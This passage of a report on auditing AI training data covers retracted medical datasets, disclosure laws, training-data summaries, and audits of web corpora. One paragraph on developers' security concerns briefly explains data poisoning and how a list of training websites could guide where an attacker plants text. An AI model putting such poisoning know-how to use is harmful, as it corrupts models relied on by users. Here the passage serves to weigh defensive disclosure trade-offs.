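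Peer review probably deserves little credit for the discovery. The Transmitter traces it to two investigations at Springer Nature in late 2025. The publisher's integrity staff were about to look into one paper when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist known for exposing dubious research, alerted them to another, in which he had noticed odd phrases that suggested machine-written text. Both papers turned out to use Piosenka's photographs. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) cites The Transmitter but credits "a sharp-eyed reviewer" at the publication stage. The Transmitter's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and comes from the publisher's head of research integrity.

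A Kaggle user had earlier raised the problem of consent in a comment, and Piosenka replied that the images were public. By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service. But Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users' copies remained on Kaggle. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted two papers that used the photographs, for unrelated reasons.

Retractions continued through 2026. In one *Retraction* (2025), *PLOS One* said it regretted not identifying the problems before publication. The paper's authors replied that they had used Kaggle data in good faith, following what they took to be standard practice in AI and computer science. Frontiers issued a *Retraction* (2026) in May against the authors' wishes, and Wiley issued another *Retraction* (2026) in August. The paper Wiley retracted used photographs that fit the same description, and it was published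 in January 2024, well after Kaggle removed the original. In March 2026, Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* reported that dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning.

### What review at the source would have caught

Reviewers at *Data* ask whether a dataset's source is well defined, and that question should have been enough to stop the autism dataset. A child psychiatrist who read Piosenka's description would have asked who made the diagnoses, and the answer would have ended the review in a few minutes. Reading the description was also the only way to catch the problem, because a reviewer could not have told from the 2,900 photographs of faces which labels were wrong.

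Who does the reviewing also matters. Springer Nature told Medical Brief's source that its automated filters cannot catch such a dataset, but that editors and reviewers would pick up the concern. Editors and reviewers had missed it dozens of times. Many of the papers went to computer science outlets, and the publisher acknowledged that awareness of ethical and privacy problems there may differ from that in psychiatry or paediatrics.

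But Kaggle has no editor who must approve a dataset, and the new NeurIPS rules do not add one. NeurIPS lists Kaggle among its four preferred hosts because the site keeps data available and generates much of the Croissant file automatically. These features make a dataset easier to find and download, whether or not its labels are correct. Piosenka would have struggled to meet the 2026 requirement for evidence that a dataset measures what it is said to measure, but the requirement would have applied only if he had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

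A sound version of the dataset would have been much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, published in October 2026, describes a set of 162 images of 92 children, recorded with their parents' consent after eight specialists had advised on the method. That is about one eighteenth as many images as Piosenka had collected from the web. Requiring that standard would have left most of the 90 papers with too little data to train on, which may help explain why no reviewer did so.

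Reviewing a dataset at its source also misses later misuse, as with Labeled Faces in the Wild. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have reported predicting people's blood type from their fingerprints, often with high accuracy. *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that researchers in Australia traced the images to a collection that never recorded blood type, and whose makers had done nothing wrong. High accuracy doesn't show that the labels are right, because a program tested on more images from the same mislabelled collection can score well by learning whatever happens to distinguish its folders.

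Wolsink (2026) reports in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* that three papers claimed to detect lying from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and listed Wolsink's public dataset as one of their two sources, although it contains no EEG recordings. Anyone who knew what EEG data looks like could have seen this by opening the files, but Wolsink was the one who noticed, after the papers were published.

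Dominy reports that the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate all new data before adding it to its medical databases. Felix Ritchie, who devised a widely used set of rules for handling sensitive data, wants a register of validated datasets and wants journals to refuse papers that use any others. Such a register could have kept out the autism photographs, because the problem was where they came from. It would be less help with the paracetamol page, because a respectable website could contain the same misplaced zero. Someone has to check the doses to find such an error, and even the strictest NeurIPS rules do not require reviewers to do that.

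## Do developers disclose enough about their data for anyone to review it?

NeurIPS reviewers can download the datasets they review, but nobody outside DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic can download the data those companies train their leading models on. Outside experts have to rely on what the companies publish about it. The companies publish more than they did in 2025, largely because of new laws, but they rarely go beyond broad categories. For example, a company may disclose that its corpus includes web pages but not which ones.

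### Four ways to describe a dataset

The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed has more than 50 questions. Gerald Piosenka could have answered three of them about his autism photographs roughly like this:

- What is each item? A photograph of a child's face, labelled autistic or not autistic.
- Where did the labels come from? From the kind of website each photograph was on. No doctor confirmed them.
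- Did the people shown consent? There is no record that they did, but the photographs were already public.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements, also in 2018, for collections of language. In a data statement, the dataset's makers describe who wrote or spoke the words, in which dialect and situation, and who labelled them. A data statement for the parents' website with the misplaced zero would show that parents wrote it, not pharmacists. Google's data cards, from 2022, contain much of the same information as a datasheet but start with an overview, then give technical details and the reasons for the makers' decisions.

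NeurIPS now requires Croissant files, which give a dataset's name, licence and files, and describe the structure of its records and what each field holds, so that software can load the data. A Croissant file for Piosenka's dataset would have listed some images and a label field, and could have been valid even if every label was wrong.

### What dataset makers fill in

Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, gives uploaders a template called a dataset card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 of these cards and found more than half of the template's 19 subsections empty in at least 57 percent of the cards. Only about two in five cards described who annotated the data, and 18 percent described who produced the source material.

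A larger study, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), covered 7,433 dataset cards. They averaged 234 words, fewer than five for each question in a datasheet. The 100 most downloaded datasets had fuller cards, but even their makers often neglected the sections a reviewer would probably want most, on how they had created the data and what users should consider before using it.

A 2022 study by Amy Heger and colleagues, based on interviews with 14 data practitioners at a large technology company, helps explain the gaps. The practitioners mostly improvised their documentation. They wanted it built into the tools they already used, and automated where possible. They also struggled to work out what someone new to the dataset would need to know. This is a good reason to let outside experts write some of the questions, since an engineer who has worked with a dataset for a year may not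 realise that a pharmacist would ask where the doses came from.

### What the leading developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twelve questions are about how a company acquired its data. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether an outside party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. The companies averaged 31 percent on the acquisition questions and 15 percent on the other five, the lowest average for any topic.

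| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. However, 55 of the questions were new and Wan and colleagues had made others stricter, so companies may not have become that much more secretive. The 2025 scores are for models from the first half of that year. IBM's full marks show that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may well insist on knowing what is in a model before they buy it.

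DeepSeek's score was for its earlier R1 model. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company got no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, although it had said that it used "public data" from the internet and "licensed data" from third parties. DeepSeek uses the same two categories in its April 2026 model card for DeepSeek-V4, so the newer model would probably score no better on that question. The card names no website, dataset, crawler or supplier, and it omits the size of the corpus, which DeepSeek gives only in its technical report. For post-training, according to the card, the research team produces pairs of questions and answers, some possibly based on what users type. The card does not describe the researchers' expertise or how anyone checks the answers. An expert could not tell from the card whether DeepSeek-V4 was trained on any medical pages.

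### The European template

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". Developers identify the model, give the approximate size of its training data, and describe their sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, machine-generated data and anything else. They also explain how they respect opt-outs from copyright holders and remove illegal content.

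Developers can report the size of their text data in one of three wide bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for accepting such ranges after campaigners had asked for exact figures on size and composition.

At first, few developers published the required summaries of their training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* reported four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group of two of the three researchers, listed 80 summaries and 46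 models that still seemed to need one. Much of the increase was probably due to the threat of fines, which the Commission's AI Office gained the power to impose on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

The lab grades summaries on up to 242 points. Small, open projects do best, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ for both. The grades rely heavily on judgement, because the graders decide how much each field matters and count optional fields as compulsory. In the January exercise, a second person checked the first person's scores instead of scoring independently. A high grade also doesn't always mean a summary contains much. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, scored 95 percent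 for usefulness because the template requires very little about such data.

### What a reader can check in one summary

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is fairly typical of the leading developers. The lab gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

| Topic | What Anthropic discloses | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 10 trillion text tokens and more than a billion images | Whether the text is nearer 11 trillion tokens or 50 trillion |
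| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and others from GitHub and Hugging Face | Which versions of Common Crawl, and which other datasets |
| Crawled websites | Its crawler, ClaudeBot, ran from March 2024 to July 2026; sites include reference, maths and document-sharing sites | Which websites |
| Licensed and private data | It used both | Who supplied them |
| User data | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it | How much |
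| Machine-generated data | It used some, partly from unreleased Anthropic models | Which models, and how much |
| Removal of illegal content | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | How well these work |

Knowing the crawler's name, the owner of the parents' website could search the site's logs for visits from ClaudeBot and block it in future. Anyone could also look for the page in Common Crawl, whose archive is public. But a match would not prove that Anthropic had used the page, because the company does not disclose which versions of the archive it took. Neither check would show whether the page survived Anthropic's filters or help a pharmacist judge how accurate the medical pages were.

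A list of crawled websites would let a curator see whether the medical pages in a model's training data came from hospitals or from shops selling supplements. The template asks for the most relevant domain names, although MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of a requirement to list the top 10 percent. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawled.

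The regulator, the AI Office, can check whether a company has completed the form correctly, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it will not check whether particular content was used. The lab's website, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance with the summary rule.

Outsiders would struggle to verify even a complete summary. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can learn from a page without ever reproducing it, so questioning the model cannot establish what was in its training data. They compare these summaries to American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but both federal agencies responsible for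 food labels gave up on random testing. Food is much easier to test than training data, because anyone can buy it and send it to a laboratory.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, the approximate number of items, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. An early version of the bill required "a description", but legislators weakened the wording after industry groups objected. The law sets no standard form for the summary and puts no agency in charge. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

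OpenAI responded with a short document saying it uses public data, data from partners, material from its users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for services from Search to Gemini, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave more detail than either. Readers can see what each company admits to using, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the three statements specific enough to guarantee any protection of copyright or personal data.

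Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data disclosure law, AB 2013. It argued that the law violates its right to free speech and that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

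xAI has published a European summary for its model Grok 4.5, and the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C for both transparency and usefulness. California's looser summary seems unlikely to reveal trade secrets that the European one did not. Requiring more detail, such as a full list of sources and how much weight each gets in training, would put trade secrets at greater risk.

### Why developers keep their data secret

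The trade-secret argument has some force, because choosing and processing data is expensive and a rival who knew the full method could skip much of that work. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in support of California, replies that governments should have wide freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. One of its lawyers says in the institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

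xAI also argues that the summaries would tell competitors more than consumers. Shen and colleagues partly agree, since they doubt that ordinary users could do much with a description of training data. But they would fix this by writing laws with journalists, academics and other specialists in mind, who could interpret the information for everyone else.

Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to disclose little. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A fine of $2,500 per violation is trivial by comparison, so a company might reasonably prefer to risk it. Disclosure helps copyright holders enforce their rights, which is partly why the EU introduced its summaries. But the risk of being sued means that a company's lawyers may object to publishing a list of websites, even when the person asking for it is a pharmacist with no interest in copyright.

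Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information. For training data, one worry is data poisoning, in which someone plants text so that a model learns something harmful. An attacker could use a list of the websites used most heavily in training to decide where to plant it. The danger from listing well-known websites seems modest, because an attacker could guess many of them. Publishing the text itself could also expose people's personal details.

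### Confidential access

These arguments mostly apply to publishing the data, and they are much weaker against showing it to a few reviewers in confidence. A pharmacist who had signed a confidentiality agreement could search for "paracetamol" on the developer's own computers and read the results without revealing anything to rivals or attackers. Some legal risk would remain, because a court might demand the reviewer's notes. The public would also have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence, as investors trust a financial auditor.

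A US court has already allowed people suing OpenAI to inspect its training data, and IBM earned the Index's point for giving an outside party direct access to its data. China's rules call for checks on samples of training data, though the developer can do the checks itself.

How much access reviewers need depends on what they want to know. Shen and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a given document is in the corpus, seeing part of the corpus, and seeing all of it. A yes-or-no answer might satisfy a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book, but it would not help the pharmacist, who doesn't know in advance which page has the wrong dose. Shen and colleagues say an auditor would need either a large random sample or the whole corpus to judge how well it represents a population. Neither the European template nor AB 2013 requires developers to provide any of these kinds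 of access.

Reviewers would also need to know that they were seeing the real training data and not a cleaned-up copy. Before training, a developer could publish a hash of the corpus, a short code computed from its contents. A matching hash would show that the reviewer had the same files, but not that the developer had trained the model on them. Cryptographers are working on proofs that every step of training used only the hashed data, but these are still far too inefficient to use on a large model. A rougher test is to compare how well the model predicts the files with how well it predicts similar text that it wasn't trained on. If it does clearly better on the files, it was probably trained on them.

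## What have audits of existing corpora found, and how much work did they take?

Anyone can download an open corpus, so outsiders can audit it without the developer's permission. Small teams have repeatedly found serious defects, sometimes within a few hours of reading, but usually after someone had trained models on the data.

Early audits of English corpora relied more on counting than on reading. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a web corpus Google had built for its T5 models, and found machine-translated text and questions from tests used to grade language models. The same year Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a belated datasheet for BookCorpus, a set of about 11,000 free e-books behind several early language models. Thousands of the books were duplicates, and the licences of many others seemed to forbid this use. By late 2023 a team led by the Allen Institute for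 AI had published "What's In My Big Data?", a set of tools for counting and searching text in large corpora. The team tried the tools on ten corpora and found that about half the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates.

### A hundred lines from each corpus

Hardly anyone had checked what web crawlers were collecting for languages with little text online. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 corpora, each covering one language in one of five large datasets. They recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages. For each corpus, a volunteer labelled about 100 random lines, or all of them if there were fewer, as usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Three of the datasets pair sentences with their supposed translations, so volunteers could also label those lines as mistranslations.

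| Dataset | Corpora checked | Average usable, all languages counted equally | Average usable, weighted by size | Corpora less than half usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Of the 205 samples, 87 were less than half usable, and 15 had no usable lines. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was actually Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. WikiMatrix paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true at the time, but a translation program trained on such pairs could start replacing one country with another.

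The two columns of averages help explain why these problems had gone unreported. More than 63 percent of mC4's sentences are in its eight largest languages, and the data for nearly all of those languages is good, so a developer who tests on them will see few problems.

The volunteers read about 21,000 lines in total. A sample took under two minutes for an English speaker reading well-formed English, and up to two hours for someone using dictionaries to decipher an unfamiliar language. Even if every sample had taken two hours, the reading would have taken 410 hours, or about ten weeks' work for one person.

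The audit went quickly partly because the standard was low. Kreutzer and colleagues told volunteers to be forgiving, and a line in the right language normally passed whether or not it was true, so the paracetamol page would have counted as usable. The low standard also meant that many lines didn't need an expert. When people who did not speak a language relabelled some CCAligned samples, they agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time on whether a line was usable.

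Repairing the data was harder than finding the faults. In the worst CCAligned corpora, filtering with a better language-identification program raised the typical share of lines in the right languages from 14 to 44 percent, but also removed more than three quarters of the good lines. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore urged dataset makers to read a sample before releasing anything. Some now do. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a multilingual web collection, speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents per language, or about 8,000 in total, and reported that the Bosnian portion was mostly Serbian. The builders ran this check themselves, so it lacked the independence of a journal review, but it came early enough for them to act on the results.

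### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online abuse, began looking into a public image dataset after a tip. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen captions that suggested images of child sexual abuse.

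Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so Thiel could not draw a sample and look at it. He used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that reduces a picture to a fingerprint, and compared the fingerprints with those of known abuse images held by child-protection organisations. He then used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find new candidates. The researchers did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed those it could.

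Thiel published his audit for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, in December 2023, about three months after he started it. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

The confirmed images amount to about one link in 5.8 million, so a person who looked at a million random images would probably have seen none. Thiel's three months were enough only because child-protection organisations had spent years compiling fingerprints of known material, and nobody keeps a comparable list of web pages with wrong drug doses.

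LAION withdrew the dataset on the day it learned of the report. LAION (2024) describes the clean-up that followed. LAION's staff compared the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and more from Thiel, again without opening the images. They removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. This total is an upper bound because many of the remaining links were probably dead. LAION also removed any links that matched a list of 399 from Human Rights Watch, some of which exposed private details about children. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal.

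Stanford and LAION both handled the disclosure badly. LAION complains that it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, though Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Computer security researchers normally warn whoever runs a faulty system first, and LAION fairly argues that a warning would have let it act sooner. But 404 Media found public chat messages showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such images might be in their data. Their filters let some through. LAION now accepts that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that everyone who builds datasets from the web also use the fingerprint lists.

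Withdrawing the list did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. LAION asked users to delete or clean their copies and published the new version in a form that makes cleaning easy, but it could not check whether they did. Models trained on the original also remained in use.

### Tracing licences by hand

Reviewers can sometimes find serious problems with a dataset without opening it. A dataset's licence sets out who may use it and for what. Developers often combine hundreds of small datasets into one collection for post-training, and the licences are easily lost or changed in the process.

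Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections back to their origins. A team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers worked out the following procedure for the licences:

1. Collect every licence reported for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites.
2. Look for one that the dataset's own makers attached to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code.
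3. Identify its type, or record that there is none.
4. Classify it by whether it permits commercial use, requires credit, or requires anyone who adapts the data to keep the same terms. If there are several licences, the strictest applies.

Volunteers also went through about 500 academic papers to find out where the text came from. The team calls the licence work "time-intensive" but doesn't say how many hours it took in total.

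The hosting sites listed no licence for about 70 percent of the datasets. The manual search reduced the share with no known licence to about 30 percent. The licences the sites did list were often wrong. Hugging Face's entries were too permissive for 27 percent of all the datasets and GitHub's for 29 percent, frequently because somebody had mistaken the code's licence for the data's. A company relying on those entries could easily have trained a commercial product on data whose makers had forbidden commercial use.

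This kind of review takes little work per example because one decision can cover many examples. One of the 44 collections contains 886 million examples in 467 datasets, so each licence covers nearly two million examples on average. The decision settles only who may use the examples, and sometimes it doesn't settle that. Mahari and colleagues recorded the terms that dataset makers had chosen, but a maker who copied text from the web may have had no right to license it.

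They published the corrected records in a searchable tool, the Data Provenance Explorer. It helps developers who think to consult it, but someone who downloads a dataset from a hosting site may still see the site's own entry.

### From 168 résumés to at least 136,000

CommonPool, another collection of web images and captions, has 12.8 billion items. Its makers released it in 2023 with a datasheet warning that it very probably contained sensitive information, and with software that blurs faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much sensitive information remained. They tried to download a random 0.1 percent of the dataset (12.8 million items), but about a fifth of the links no longer worked.

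To find résumés, the auditors used software to read the text in every image and search it for terms such as "curriculum vitae". This produced 3,634 images that they could still download. They checked these by hand and discarded anything illegible or obviously fake, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if at least three details, such as a middle name, job title or university, matched a public profile or news story. That left 168 résumés of apparently real people.

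The sample was one thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 résumés found in it give a best single estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues give a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error, and cautiously report the lower figure in their summary. The true number could well be higher than the range, because the search was in English and would miss any résumé whose owner had no public profile. Some of the 168 résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

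The researchers tested CommonPool's face-blurring on a smaller sample of 100,000 images. In 1,445 images, an Amazon face detector reported a face where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed that 854 showed real people. The others were drawings or mistakes by Amazon's software. At that rate, the full dataset would contain 100 million to 119 million images with faces that CommonPool's software fails to blur. Most of these faces are small and may be hard to recognise.

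The team looked at roughly 5,000 images for these two estimates, and more in separate searches that found passports, credit cards and driving licences. Checking by hand made the numbers credible, because the program that flagged personal details had often mistaken random strings of digits for identity numbers. By then people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times.

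### Audits since late 2025

In recent audits, software has taken over more of the search. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26.5-million-document Slovak part of FineWeb2, a popular open corpus covering more than a thousand languages. They gave counting and search tools to an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, let it open up to 300 documents, and asked it to look for systematic defects without telling it what kind to expect. The three runs cost $2.21 to $2.84 each.

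All three runs found the same content farm, a network of machine-written pages on free hosting services. It accounts for 1.4 million documents, which make up 5.3 percent of the Slovak documents and 12.3 percent of the words. The agent also found pornographic spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak. A native speaker then labelled 255 documents without knowing which search had produced them. For six of the agent's seven findings, between 53 and 100 percent of the documents were defective, compared with 8 percent of a random selection. The seventh was no worse than the random selection, so somebody who reads the language should check what an agent reports.

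The agent may not have been necessary. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a simple rule, such as a low score from the program that identifies languages. The best of these rules led to more confirmed problems than any agent run, at less than half the price. The agent was better at measuring the extent of each problem.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, looked for spam in the vocabulary of 11 open Chinese corpora. They trained a tokenizer on a sample of each corpus, because phrases from gambling or pornography sites become single tokens if they occur often enough. A language model then used web searches to sort the tokens by topic. Polluted tokens made up 0.5 percent of the total in the cleanest corpus and 83 percent in OSCAR's Chinese portion.

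Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, and most everyday Chinese words are shorter, so their result does not mean that 83 percent of the Chinese pages in OSCAR are spam. Still, Kreutzer and colleagues had rated OSCAR the cleanest of their five datasets, with 99 percent of lines usable when weighted by size. The two teams may have used different releases, but they were also looking for different things. A gambling advert in fluent Chinese is spam but also good Chinese, so a corpus full of such adverts can pass one audit and fail another.

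*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) criticizes research on training data for relying too much on small samples, and describes an effort to index the FineWeb corpus to make it searchable.

Medical imaging has more formal standards. In October 2026 the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published TRAM-AI, a 14-item checklist that 33 international experts had agreed on for public datasets of scans. Yesil Science's *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (2026) describes a trial of it on ten datasets. Nine met the items on removing patients' identities and using a trusted repository. Only three had a standard split between training and test scans, and only one provided an automatic check for corrupted files. Ten datasets are too few to show much about the thousands available. Like the Croissant checks, these items do not cover whether the labels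 are right.

### OPEN-1B, a training run built for auditors

None of these audits establishes whether a particular model was trained on the data examined. Even when a developer publishes both the model and its data, outsiders normally can't repeat the training and get the same model. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition gives a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. These differences grow over a long training run. If a developer had also used some undisclosed data, an auditor who repeated the training and got a different model could not tell whether the cause was that data or rounding.

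*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a small language model that avoids this problem. The company Gensyn wrote software that forces every type of chip to do the arithmetic in the same order, and fixed the sequence in which the model received its text. It published the data, the code, and a copy of the model saved every 100 training steps. An auditor can replay any step on an ordinary computer, and the result should match Gensyn's in every digit. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

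This goes further than the comparisons available for other models, which can show only that a developer probably used certain files. An auditor could in principle find the step at which OPEN-1B processed a given web page. Replaying that step would confirm that the page was in the training data, but not that its contents were true. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its makers had to give up some speed to make the arithmetic repeatable. No leading developer has trained a model this way.

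### What the effort bought

| Audit | What people examined | Known effort | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | About 21,000 lines | 51 volunteers, at most two hours a sample | 87 of 205 corpora less than half usable | Advice to read samples before release |
| Thiel | Matches between fingerprints, not the images | About three months | 1,008 confirmed illegal images | Withdrawal, then a cleaned release |
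| Mahari and colleagues | Licences of 1,858 datasets and about 500 papers | Hours not given | No licence listed for about 70% | A public database of corrected records |
| Hong and colleagues | At least 5,000 images | Hours not given | At least 136,000 résumés and 100 million unblurred faces | Recommendations to lawmakers and developers |
| Šuppa and colleagues | 255 documents | One native speaker, and under $9 for three agent runs | A content farm of 1.4 million documents | Reusable tests for future crawls |

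These audits found a lot, partly because they looked for defects that are easier to find. A sample of a hundred lines is enough to show that most of a corpus is in the wrong language. A content farm is easy to remove once someone has noticed it, because its pages share a few web addresses. The abuse images were extremely rare, but the auditors had a list to check against. An isolated false statement on a respectable website is rare, shares no address with others like it, and appears on no list. None of these five audits would have caught the paracetamol page, so how much work they took is a poor guide to how much it would take to check a corpus for accuracy.

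Audits are also biased because they can only cover published datasets. LAION took the blame for images its filters had missed, while companies that had scraped the same web privately faced no such inspection. LAION argues that open data is safer because outsiders can find its faults, and the clean-up supports that argument.

Corrections also tend to come late. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before Thiel began his audit, and CommonPool for two years before its privacy audit. Models had already been trained on mC4 and WikiMatrix when the volunteers read them. Some problems will always be found late, but having Hawaiian speakers spend a few hours reading mC4 before its release would have cost almost nothing.

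When auditors find a problem, often nobody has a clear duty to fix it. LAION acted quickly over material that was illegal to possess, but was less helpful to a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting them was responsible, since the makers "are not hosting any of these images".

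Privacy law may put the duty on the companies that train models on CommonPool. Hong and colleagues argue that European data protection law can apply to any of them, although California's law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. Companies seldom disclose which datasets they use, so an auditor who finds someone's passport in CommonPool has no reliable way of knowing which companies to tell.

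## How long would experts need to read a modern corpus, and what would it cost?

Having experts read all of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining data once would take about 1.7 billion hours and cost about $116 billion. At the pace of journal referees, it would cost about $2 trillion. These totals are rough, but every plausible estimate far exceeds the cost of training the model. Post-training data is much more manageable, because experts could check every item in a set of 100,000 for about $10 million.

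### One reading of the corpus

The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 32 trillion tokens. That is about 24 trillion words at three words to every four tokens, the ratio that the statistics website Our World in Data uses.

People read more slowly than textbooks used to claim. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of 18,573 readers and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The figure most often quoted is 300, and much of the evidence for it came from people reading short or easy passages. At Brysbaert's average, the sum is:

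24 trillion words ÷ 238 words a minute = 101 billion minutes = 1.68 billion hours

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that journal reviewers' time is worth $69.25 an hour. This is the average of the US salaries of a postdoctoral researcher ($65,000) and a full professor ($179,736), divided by 1,767 working hours a year. If experts were paid at that rate, reading the corpus once would cost $116 billion.

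At these rates, an expert would read the 300-word paracetamol page with the misplaced zero in 76 seconds, which would cost $1.45. The corpus is as long as 80 billion such pages.

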